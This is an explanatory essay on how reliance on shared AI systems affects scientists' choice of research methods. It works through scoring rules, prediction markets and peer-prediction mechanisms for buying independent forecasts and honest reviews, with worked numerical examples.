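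| How chemists choose | On A | On B | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone seeks the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Best possible split | 57 | 43 | 83% |

This doesn't work if a method needs many people before it gets anywhere. Suppose instead that a method's chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/25, so that it reaches its full value p at 25 people. If everyone used A, a chemist who switched to B alone would have only a 0.14% chance of the prize, so nobody would switch. If a laboratory of five switched together, each member would have a 0.62% chance, slightly more than they had with A. Others would then gain by joining them, until about a third of the chemists used B. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can switch a whole group to another method may help a large community stop relying on a single approach.

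### What the priority rule adds

The priority rule has two parts, which Rubin and Schneider (2021) quote in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*. Scientists get credit for achievement and not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating effort when a second success adds little. As Romero summarizes the argument, a scheme that gave credit to programs whether or not they finished first would also spread scientists across programs, but the priority rule sends more of them to promising programs, which are more likely to finish first.

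To compare the two, suppose that methods A and B can both work, that their chances of success are independent, and that each is equally likely to come first if both succeed. The result depends on how the members of a successful group share the credit.

| Who gets credit | How a group shares it | On A | On B | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful group | Equally | 72 | 28 | 67.8% |
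| Only the first | Equally | 80 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Every successful group | By contribution | 57 | 43 | 68.1% |
| Only the first | By contribution | 59 | 41 | 68.1% |
| Best possible split | | 63 | 37 | 68.2% |

If chemists get credit in proportion to what they add to their group's chance of success, the priority rule moves them slightly closer to the best split, as Strevens argues. If they share credit equally, too many already choose A, and the rule makes this worse. In this example, though, the exact split matters much less than having someone on B, since the chance of success would be only 60% if nobody used it.

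### When everyone asks the same AI

Scientists already consult AI about what to work on. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring research directions, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once the scientists were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

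Suppose, as before, that only one of the chemists' methods can work, and that everyone takes their estimates from the same AI. If the AI overstates or understates both methods' chances by the same factor, the split doesn't change. The table shows what happens if the AI is right about A but may be wrong about B, which has a true chance of working of 30%.

| AI's estimate for B | Chemists on B | True chance of discovery |
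|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37 | 83% |
| 30% (correct) | 28 | 81% |
| 15% | 7 | 68% |
| 10% | 0 | 60% |

Overrating B, the neglected method, helps a little here, because credit-seekers otherwise crowd into A. Underrating B does much more harm than overrating it does good. If the AI puts B's chance below about 12%, nobody uses B, so nobody produces the results that would correct the estimate. In that case, if ten of the 100 chemists had independently arrived at the true figure of 30%, all ten would use B, and the chance of discovery would be 71% instead of 60%.

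A chemist who alone knows that B has a 30% chance can also benefit from the AI's error, raising their own chance of the prize from 0.6% to 1.5% by switching to B. This is a rival payoff, but the chemist first needs some reason to doubt the AI. If winning is worth $1 million to the chemist, a pilot experiment with a 10% chance of revealing B's promise has a private value of about $870.

The chemist would also have a reason to keep the pilot result secret. If it became public, 27 others would switch to B, and the chemist's chance of the prize would fall back to about 0.8%, while the community's chance of discovery would rise to 81%. The priority rule rewards publishing a discovery, but it can discourage scientists from revealing early evidence that would expose a shared error. Giving credit for the pilot result itself would reduce this problem.

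Kitcher's chemists also know how many others are using each method. If they all received the same recommendation on the same morning and couldn't see each other's choices, they might all pick A. An AI could prevent this by telling them how many people it had already advised to use A.

### Why exposing an error may earn little

Romero objects that the case for the priority rule assumes the winner's finding is correct. If it is, a second team that repeats the experiment adds little. But reviewers check a paper's methods without repeating its experiments, so authors can get credit for a finding that later fails to replicate. Romero cites a project that could replicate only about 39% of published psychology findings. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other scientists had cited the papers that failed about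 as often as those that replicated.

If 61% of first findings don't replicate, a second experiment is often more useful than the priority rule implies, but it earns little prestige because someone else has already claimed the discovery. A scientist who shows that the AI model everyone uses was wrong about a drug may get credit if this leads to a better drug, but probably not for reporting only that the predicted effect is absent. The priority rule therefore encourages scientists to find alternatives to a mistaken approach more than it encourages them to run routine checks of it. Those checks need other support, such as a grant or a cash reward for finding errors.

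Romero also notes that a false result will replicate if the original researchers and the people who repeat their work use instruments with the same faulty calibration. The same could happen if both teams use the same flawed AI model to analyze their data.

### Races and uneven credit

Credit for being first also rewards haste. Averaging 100 measurements instead of 25 halves the standard error, but at a steady pace it takes four times as long, and a rival may publish in the meantime. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a model by Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan in which simulated scientists compete to publish first and the habits of the more successful ones spread. These scientists come to use smaller samples, which makes their results less reliable. One remedy is "scoop protection", where journals also publish the work of the team that finishes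 second.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar pattern in earlier work on protein structures. The proteins with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition, and researchers solved them faster but less accurately. Having more time to work may therefore be another reason for careful scientists to prefer a neglected approach.

However, teams that lose a race still get more credit than the priority rule would give them. Stein (2021) found that teams whose rivals beat them to a result were only 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations. A second team that is already working can therefore still expect to publish its result, which gives science some independent confirmation. The prospect of publishing a close second doesn't help a team that would have to start after the first result is out.

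Rubin and Schneider object that credit comes from individual scientists, not from "the scientific community" as a single body. Scientists credit the discoveries they happen to hear about, and they are more likely to hear about those made by well-connected people. James Sakoda published a model of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, and it had roots in a dissertation from 20 years earlier, but social scientists call it the Schelling model. Rubin and Schneider show that this process can put scientists from marginalized groups at a disadvantage and draw people away from the best split between approaches. In the chemists' example, if they expected only half the usual credit for succeeding with B, seven would use it instead of 28. The number falls by the same amount when the AI halves its estimate of B's chance of success.

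### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 such papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it started leading projects about 1.4 years earlier.

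AI-assisted research also covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers and 1,000 others from the same field, and measured the distance from each sample's center to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI-assisted papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI work.

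Hao and colleagues describe the first result as a 4.63% reduction in the volume of topics studied, but it doesn't count topics that scientists abandoned. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without reducing the range of science as a whole. Most of the study period also predates chatbots. The productivity gap persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

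The amount of AI-assisted research on a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding. The availability of data seemed to matter much more. This suggests how AI could make scientists less likely to choose a neglected approach. If AI tripled the credit that chemists could expect from method A, which has plenty of data, and did nothing for method B, none of them would use B, even if they all knew its true chance of success. The 3.02 figure isn't proof that AI has such a large effect, because the scientists who adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways.

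### Or does it open up neglected proteins?

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that research moved towards neglected subjects after the release of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

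The number of new experimental structures hardly changed through early 2024, though scientists might have been expected to stop doing the experiments. The structures continued to appear in leading journals at similar rates, and researchers did not shift noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicted with less confidence. Hill and Stein note that a 2026 study by Qian did find such a shift within narrow classes of proteins.

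These experiments are useful checks on AlphaFold. In one comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, cited by Hill and Stein, AlphaFold misplaced an estimated 10% or so of the amino acids it had positioned with very high confidence. Experiments can also show what shape a protein takes when it binds to a particular drug. Still, Hill and Stein warn that the steady rate may partly reflect incentives, since experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for even when its value has fallen. If so, some of the checking continues because of habit and job security.

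The experiments have also become less independent of the AI. Researchers who use X-ray crystallography often start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their measurements. For proteins with no close experimental match, more than half of the researchers who reported a starting structure used an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period. The measurements can still contradict the prediction, but these researchers rely partly on the prediction to interpret them.

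Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by tracking papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold revealed little new about them, and they served as the comparison group. Before AlphaFold's release, research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates. Afterwards, research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to the comparison group, depending on how the researchers counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%.

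This was a real change of direction, but from a very low level. Proteins with known structures had previously attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as those without, so a relative rise of 20% would narrow the gap only to between 7.5 and 15 times. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) used the same release and also found that AI can redirect scientists' attention.

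### More ideas than anyone can test

AI can also leave scientists with more ideas than they have time to test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Respondents also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and leaning towards safer questions. These are the scientists' own impressions, and many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

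Who chooses what to test matters more when there is a backlog. Suppose ten laboratories can each test ten of the same 40 hypotheses. If they all follow one AI's ranking, they test the same ten and leave the other 30 untested. If each chooses independently at random, any given hypothesis has a 94% chance of being tested by at least one laboratory. Credit for being first encourages laboratories to test different hypotheses, because ten teams that test the same one compete for a single discovery. But competition for credit won't get a good hypothesis tested if the AI ranks it so low that no laboratory considers it worth the cost.

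### What could reconcile the findings

Hao and colleagues and Hill and Stein could both be right, even about the same field, because they count different papers. Hao and colleagues compare papers that visibly use AI with papers that don't, while Hill and Stein count all research on a protein, whether or not it used AI. By 2024 only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold's main publications. So a paper by a biologist who looked up a predicted structure and then ran an ordinary experiment might add to the rise that Hill and Stein found, while Hao and colleagues would count it as non-AI research.

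Which approach AI favors also depends on the kind of AI. Many of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study analyze existing data, so they are most useful where scientists have already collected plenty. In the chemists' example, such tools raise the reward for working on A. AlphaFold provided new information about proteins that few people had studied, and a tool like that improves the prospects of B. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise argue that the returns to AI differ by field and by stage of research.

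Scientists' own choices seem to favor the first pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the study found scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. AlphaFold's developers, by contrast, published predictions for almost every known protein, including ones no scientist had asked about.

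Hill and Stein found no comparable rise in early-stage drug research on the newly predicted proteins, though this estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of their research private. One possible reason is that drug developers need to know what a protein does in a disease before they test drugs on it, and a predicted structure alone doesn't tell them. Finding out takes slow experiments on cells and animals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that a backlog of such experiments will build up as AI makes hypotheses almost effortless to produce.

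## Can independent forecasts be bought when the outcome will be known?

Buyers can get independent forecasts if they pay forecasters for improving on the AI's forecast and enough money depends on the result. A buyer who pays for accuracy alone will mostly pay people to copy the AI. The amount at stake has to grow as improvements become rarer, and by the end of 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones. This applies to questions with a definite outcome, such as whether a drug will win approval by June, while judgments that nobody can verify need other methods.

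### A payment that rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects most by reporting true beliefs. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, gives a forecaster who reports the probability y a score of

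1 − (y − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects

1 − p(1 − y)² − (1 − p)y² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

The report y appears only in the last term, which is zero when y = p and lowers the score otherwise, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% loses 0.04 on average. The logarithmic rule, which *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives as another example, has the same property. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

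But an honest forecast need not be independent. If an AI forecasts 20% and a forecaster who knows nothing else believes it, reporting 20% is honest. If the AI is right about the probability, that report scores 0.84 on average. When a perfect score pays $10,000, the forecaster receives an average of $8,400 without doing any work.

### Paying for improvement over the AI

The buyer can subtract the AI's own score. If the AI's forecast is q and the payment scale is S dollars, the forecaster then gets

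S × [(q − x)² − (y − x)²].

A forecaster who copies the AI's forecast, q, earns nothing, while one who believes the probability is p and reports it expects to earn S(p − q)², where S scales the payment. For example, if the AI's forecast is 20% and the forecaster's investigation supports 70%, the expected gain is S(0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25S.

The forecaster has to decide whether to investigate before knowing what the investigation will find. If investigating changes the forecast by 50 percentage points in only 2% of cases and barely changes it in the rest, the expected gain is 0.005 times the stakes, S. S must then be at least 200 times the cost of investigating, or $10,000 for a $50 check. Smaller discoveries need much higher stakes, because the gain depends on the square of the change. If the successful 2% of investigations moved the forecast only from 20% to 30%, S would have to be 5,000 times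 the cost.

The buyer would pay an average of $50 per question, though, not $10,000. Over 50 questions, a forecaster would spend $2,500 on checks, find one reason to report 70% and expect to be paid $2,500 for it. The average payment equals the cost of a check and is far less than the $100,000 that one check was worth to all 10,000 users together in the earlier example.

Subtracting the AI's score from a forecaster's score doesn't increase the forecaster's incentive to check. The forecaster can't change the AI's score, so a check adds the same $50 to their expected pay with or without the subtraction. The subtraction only saves the buyer from paying $8,400 to everyone who copies the AI's forecast.

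### Who bears the losses

The forecaster who reports 70% gains $5,500 if the event happens and owes $4,500 if it doesn't. Few people would risk $4,500 to recover the $50 cost of checking, and the buyer may have no practical way to collect.

Risk aversion also distorts reports. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a cautious forecaster will move their report towards 50%, which scores 0.75 whatever happens. When the buyer subtracts the AI's score, the safe report is the AI's own forecast, so cautious people will stay closer to the AI than their evidence justifies. One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.91 gives a 91% chance. Honest reporting is then best whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk, provided the prize is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the ordinary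 quadratic rule requires both this condition and indifference to risk.

If the buyer can't charge forecasters for losses at all, it has to add a guaranteed payment that covers the worst possible loss. This restores the plain score, which pays $8,400 for copying.

### Rules designed to reward investigation

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate when every score must lie between 0 and 1. The best rule depends only on the shared starting forecast. If that is the AI's 20%, the rule is equivalent to offering a choice between two bets.

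| Forecaster's choice | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score at 20% | Expected score at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Below 20% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.075 |

A forecaster who accepts the AI's forecast is indifferent between the two bets. One who finds evidence for 70% gains 0.625 by choosing the first bet instead of the second. If that happens in 2% of cases, investigating is worth 0.0125 on average, so the scale has to be 80 times the cost of investigating instead of 200 times. If investigating costs $50 and the scale is $4,000, someone who copies the AI gets $800 on average, and someone who investigates gets $850 before subtracting the $50.

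The buyer still pays $850 for a $50 check because nobody can end up owing money. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) studies this problem more generally, for payments that can't be negative but have no upper limit.

The two bets pay for the right direction regardless of the exact figure, so a forecaster earns the same for reporting 30% as for reporting 90%. Adding a small payment based on the quadratic rule fixes this. The buyer also has to know what forecasters believed at the start, which used to be hard to find out. A widely used AI makes this easier, as long as forecasters start from its answer. Forecasters who already think the AI overestimates such events can take the second bet without investigating.

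Buyers can save more by linking questions. Suppose a forecaster covers 50 questions, all with an AI forecast of 20%, and then picks one for the two bets. Someone who investigates all 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that deserves a forecast of 70%. A scale of about $7,800 would repay the $2,500 cost, and a copier would get about $1,600 for the whole set, compared with $40,000 if the buyer scored every question. But an investigator would stop after finding the first such question. One remedy is to require several correct predictions. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) analyzes threshold rules of this kind.

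Two other designs reward precision. According to Li and colleagues, Osband (1989) pays forecasters to reduce their uncertainty, under constraints that make the quadratic rule the best one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarizes work by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021). In their model, an expert must predict the chance that a biased coin will land heads and can flip it beforehand at a fixed cost per flip. They derive an index of the error each proper rule leads to, and find the rule that minimizes that error.

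Under the quadratic rule, extra flips soon become expensive. Suppose every bias is equally likely, each flip costs $1, and the expert decides in advance how many flips to make. The expert will then make 39 flips if the scale is $10,000, but getting 80 flips takes a scale of $40,000.

### Planting mistakes for people to find

The payment for a correct answer has to be high because the AI is seldom wrong, but a buyer can deliberately change how often it is wrong. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study workers who review an AI's answers. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker can catch a fraction e of its errors at a personal cost of e²/2. If the buyer pays R for each correct answer, the worker chooses e = Rp. Getting workers to catch half of the errors takes R = 25 when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and R = 250 when it is wrong 0.2% of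 the time. Yin and colleagues prove that if payment depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to motivate workers grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Bastani and Cachon (2025) had identified this problem for simpler payments.

Their solution is to replace the AI's answer with a wrong one on a few tasks whose correct answers the buyer knows, and to pay workers a bonus for catching it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, workers again catch half the errors, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses average 0.25 per task, about a hundredth of what the buyer would otherwise pay at a 2% error rate.

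Planting errors works only if workers can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but may be in short supply. Whether reused or made up, planted errors don't include ones that nobody has discovered yet. If an undiscovered shared error looks different from the known ones, people may become good at catching planted errors and still miss it.

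A buyer can also pay for independence itself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can follow an AI or work out the answer alone. If a wrong answer leaves the person $1,000 worse off than a right one and working alone costs $50, they will follow an AI that is up to five percentage points less accurate than they are. In an experiment, 180 people classified distorted images under one of three payment schemes with the same maximum payout. When every correct answer reached independently earned a bonus, people pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A larger bonus, available only when the AI had low confidence, reduced overreliance and improved results. Like uncertainty displays, this bonus doesn't help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

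### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule lets many forecasters take turns revising one shared forecast. Each gets the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. The table uses quadratic scores and starts from the AI's forecast of 20%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster moves 20% to 70% | +0.55 | −0.45 |
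| Second forecaster moves 70% to 60% | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Buyer's total payment | 0.48 | −0.32 |

The total is what the buyer would have paid one person for moving the forecast from 20% to 60%, so adding forecasters doesn't increase it. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing. If two people find the same evidence, only the first to use it gets paid.

Hanson's best-known version uses the logarithmic rule and works like a market. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if their outcome occurs, and an automated market maker sets the price by a formula. Someone who moves the price from 20% to 70% gains b × ln(0.7/0.2) if the event happens and loses b × ln(0.8/0.3) if it doesn't. The forecast buyer chooses b. If b is $100, the trader gains $125 or loses $98. With the same b and a starting price of 20%, the forecast buyer can lose at most $161, however many people trade.

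A prediction market rewards traders for new information, but it can't create any when they all think alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of a small Llama model answered questions about common misconceptions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 made almost no difference. The traders followed a fixed betting rule and had no way to gather evidence, so the experiment tests how well a market pools existing opinions, not whether payment leads traders to find new information.

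Human traders also rely on the price they see. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports that Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Traders relying entirely on their own evidence would have had reason to reverse the shifts. A price alone doesn't show why it moved, so *Tell Me Why* (2025) models experts who can submit their reasons along with their forecasts, though doing so takes effort.

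### When only the winner gets paid

Many contests rank forecasters by a proper score and reward only the best, which removes the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting 95%, that forecaster would instead win if it does happen, which they believe has an 80% chance.

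When everyone has the same AI advice, such a contest can also reward contestants for reporting forecasts they don't believe. Suppose ten contestants all accept the AI's forecast of 20% and split the prize if they tie. If they all report 20%, each can expect 10% of the prize on average. Someone who reports 19% instead wins the whole prize 80% of the time, so the others have a reason to go lower still. Once nine of them have reached 0%, the tenth can double their expected share, from 10% to 20%, by reporting 100%. That report would look like independent judgment even though the tenth contestant has no evidence against the AI's forecast.

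Contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, said he had modeled the other entries as well as the games and then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. However, Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, although better ways of combining honest forecasts usually do better than simple averaging.

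Their own solution is a lottery. Each of n entrants wins with probability

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n.

Honest forecasting then maximizes each entrant's chance of winning, but the prize must be large to make checking worthwhile. With ten entrants, a check that improves the expected score by 0.005 raises the chance of winning by 0.0005, so the prize has to be $100,000 to cover a check that costs $50. An ordinary contest can motivate people with a smaller prize, but their forecasts will be less honest.

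### AI and human forecasters at the end of 2026

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score against the professionals, where 0 means equal performance, was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 in the summer contest, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. In the spring contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

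Another comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

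### Do forecasters add anything to what they see?

Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see an earlier market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compared their scores with the market's. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

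Two entries came close to beating the market: an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast. Over 57 questions, the superforecasters' quadratic score was better than the market's by an average of 0.0173 per question. A buyer who paid $10,000 times the improvement in score would owe the superforecasters $173 per question and Cassi's system $220. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the cost of one AI forecast at $8 and of a team of human superforecasters at tens of thousands of dollars. At those prices, the payment would mainly attract other AI systems. These may well improve on the first AI's forecast, but they are less likely to expose an error that all the systems share.

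Many top human forecasters aren't fully independent either. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. People who see AI forecasts tend to blend them with their own. In an experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AIs and then gave a final answer, in which their first forecast had a weight of 0.35.

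Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, looked more closely at how people use AI. In this pilot study, 77 people, 42 of them with an AI, forecast real questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The table gives the average squared error on a scale from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% scores 25.

| Forecaster | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
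| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Average of the four AI models alone | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

Only the nine people in the fourth row improved on the AI. Their improvement over the best models, which had an error of 4.6, would earn $80 per question on the $10,000 scale. They did not beat the market. Ming sorted people into these groups after the fact. Participants worked in teams of three, so the nine may represent very few separate cases. Participants also got $20 per session regardless of accuracy, which gave them little reason to look for what the AI had missed.

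Another 30 people used a small model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main experiment. Almost everyone disliked the model, and satisfaction averaged between 1 and 2 out of 10.

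## Can honest judgments be bought when no one can verify the answer?

Buyers can get honest judgments without knowing the right answer, but only if the people they pay have no easier way to agree than by telling the truth. No later outcome settles whether a research proposal was promising or a reply to a customer was tactful. Peer prediction deals with this by paying people according to how their reports compare with other people's. When everyone can consult the same AI, they can agree more easily by repeating its answer, and peer prediction may pay them all for doing so. Occasional checks by someone the buyer trusts work better, unless the AI's judgments are as good as those of the people being paid.

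### Two reviewers and one proposal

The obvious method, paying two reviewers whenever they agree, discourages unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why with an example. Suppose a grant proposal is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a careful reading leaves a good impression of 85% of strong proposals and 45% of weak ones. A reviewer with a poor impression still thinks there is a 54% chance that the other reviewer's impression was good, so a reviewer paid only for agreement will say "good" anyway.

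Miller and colleagues instead have the buyer turn each report into a forecast of the other reviewer's report. "Good" becomes a forecast of 71% that the other will say "good", and "poor" becomes a forecast of 54%. The buyer then pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, the scores are:

| | Other says "good" | Other says "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "good" | 0.917 | 0.494 |
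| Reviewer says "poor" | 0.784 | 0.713 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a poor impression expects 0.751 for saying so and 0.720 for hiding it. A reviewer with a good impression also does better by being honest.

Reading the proposal takes effort, so the buyer has to pay enough per point to make reading worthwhile. A reviewer who says "good" without reading expects to score 0.769 points, and one who reads and reports honestly expects 0.780. If reading costs the reviewer $50, the buyer has to pay about $4,600 per point. The buyer can subtract the same fixed sum from every payment without changing these incentives.

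Honesty is a reviewer's best strategy only if the other reviewer is honest too. If both say "good" without reading anything, each gets 0.917. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because neither reviewer gains by changing strategy alone and the buyer learns nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two people answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty.

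### The Bayesian truth serum

The buyer in this example has to know the 85% and 45% figures. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which avoids this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how common each answer will be. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, the buyer then learns from the respondents what it would otherwise have to know in advance. Someone who gives answer k scores

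ln(x_k/y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(z_j/x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and z_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one. (Prelec's general formula lets the buyer choose how much weight the second term gets.)

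Suppose ten colleagues judge whether an AI-written summary is misleading. Ten is too few for the method's guarantees, but enough to show the arithmetic.

| Answer | People | Predicted share of "misleading" | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 4 | 30% | +0.95 | −0.02 | +0.92 |
| Not misleading | 6 | 10% | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.62 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "misleading" is 16%, but 40% gave that answer, so the minority earns more than the majority.

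The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the summary misleading will expect that opinion to be more common than someone who disagrees would. Each person should therefore expect their own true opinion to be surprisingly common. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that the serum essentially pays for what a person's answer reveals about the group's combined information, beyond what one random peer's answer reveals.

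The serum needs many respondents because it compares predictions with observed frequencies, though later versions work with as few as three people. The serum also does not guarantee effort. With the two terms weighted equally, as here, the scores always add up to zero. The average score is therefore zero whether everyone investigates or everyone copies an AI, and copying takes less work.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

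Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way in 2013 to stop people from getting paid for always saying "good". Each reviewer judges several proposals, some of which the other reviewer also judges. A reviewer gets a point for agreeing with the other on a shared proposal, and loses a point if their reports on two different proposals match. The expected score is

P(reports on the same proposal match) − P(reports on different proposals match).

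Honest reviewers agree on the same proposal 62.5% of the time. Each has a good impression 65% of the time, so their reports on different proposals match 54.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.08. Reviewers who always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they score zero. A point now has to be worth only $625 to cover $50 of reading.

This rule can fail to reward honesty when there are more than two possible answers. A grader who gives an essay 4 out of 5 may reasonably expect the next grader to give it a 5, and Shnayder and colleagues found this pattern in grades on a large online course platform. They therefore count two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same task more often than by chance. If people have no other source of information about the task, no strategy pays more than honesty under their rule, and making no effort pays strictly less.

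### When both reviewers ask the same AI

Suppose both reviewers can also paste the proposal into the same AI model, which gives them the same answer. As a worst case, assume the model's answers are unrelated to quality, but 65% of them are "good", the same share as for careful readers.

| What both reviewers do | Score under peer prediction | Score for agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.780 | 0.08 |
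| Always say "good" | 0.917 | 0 |
| Copy the AI | 0.845 | 0.455 |

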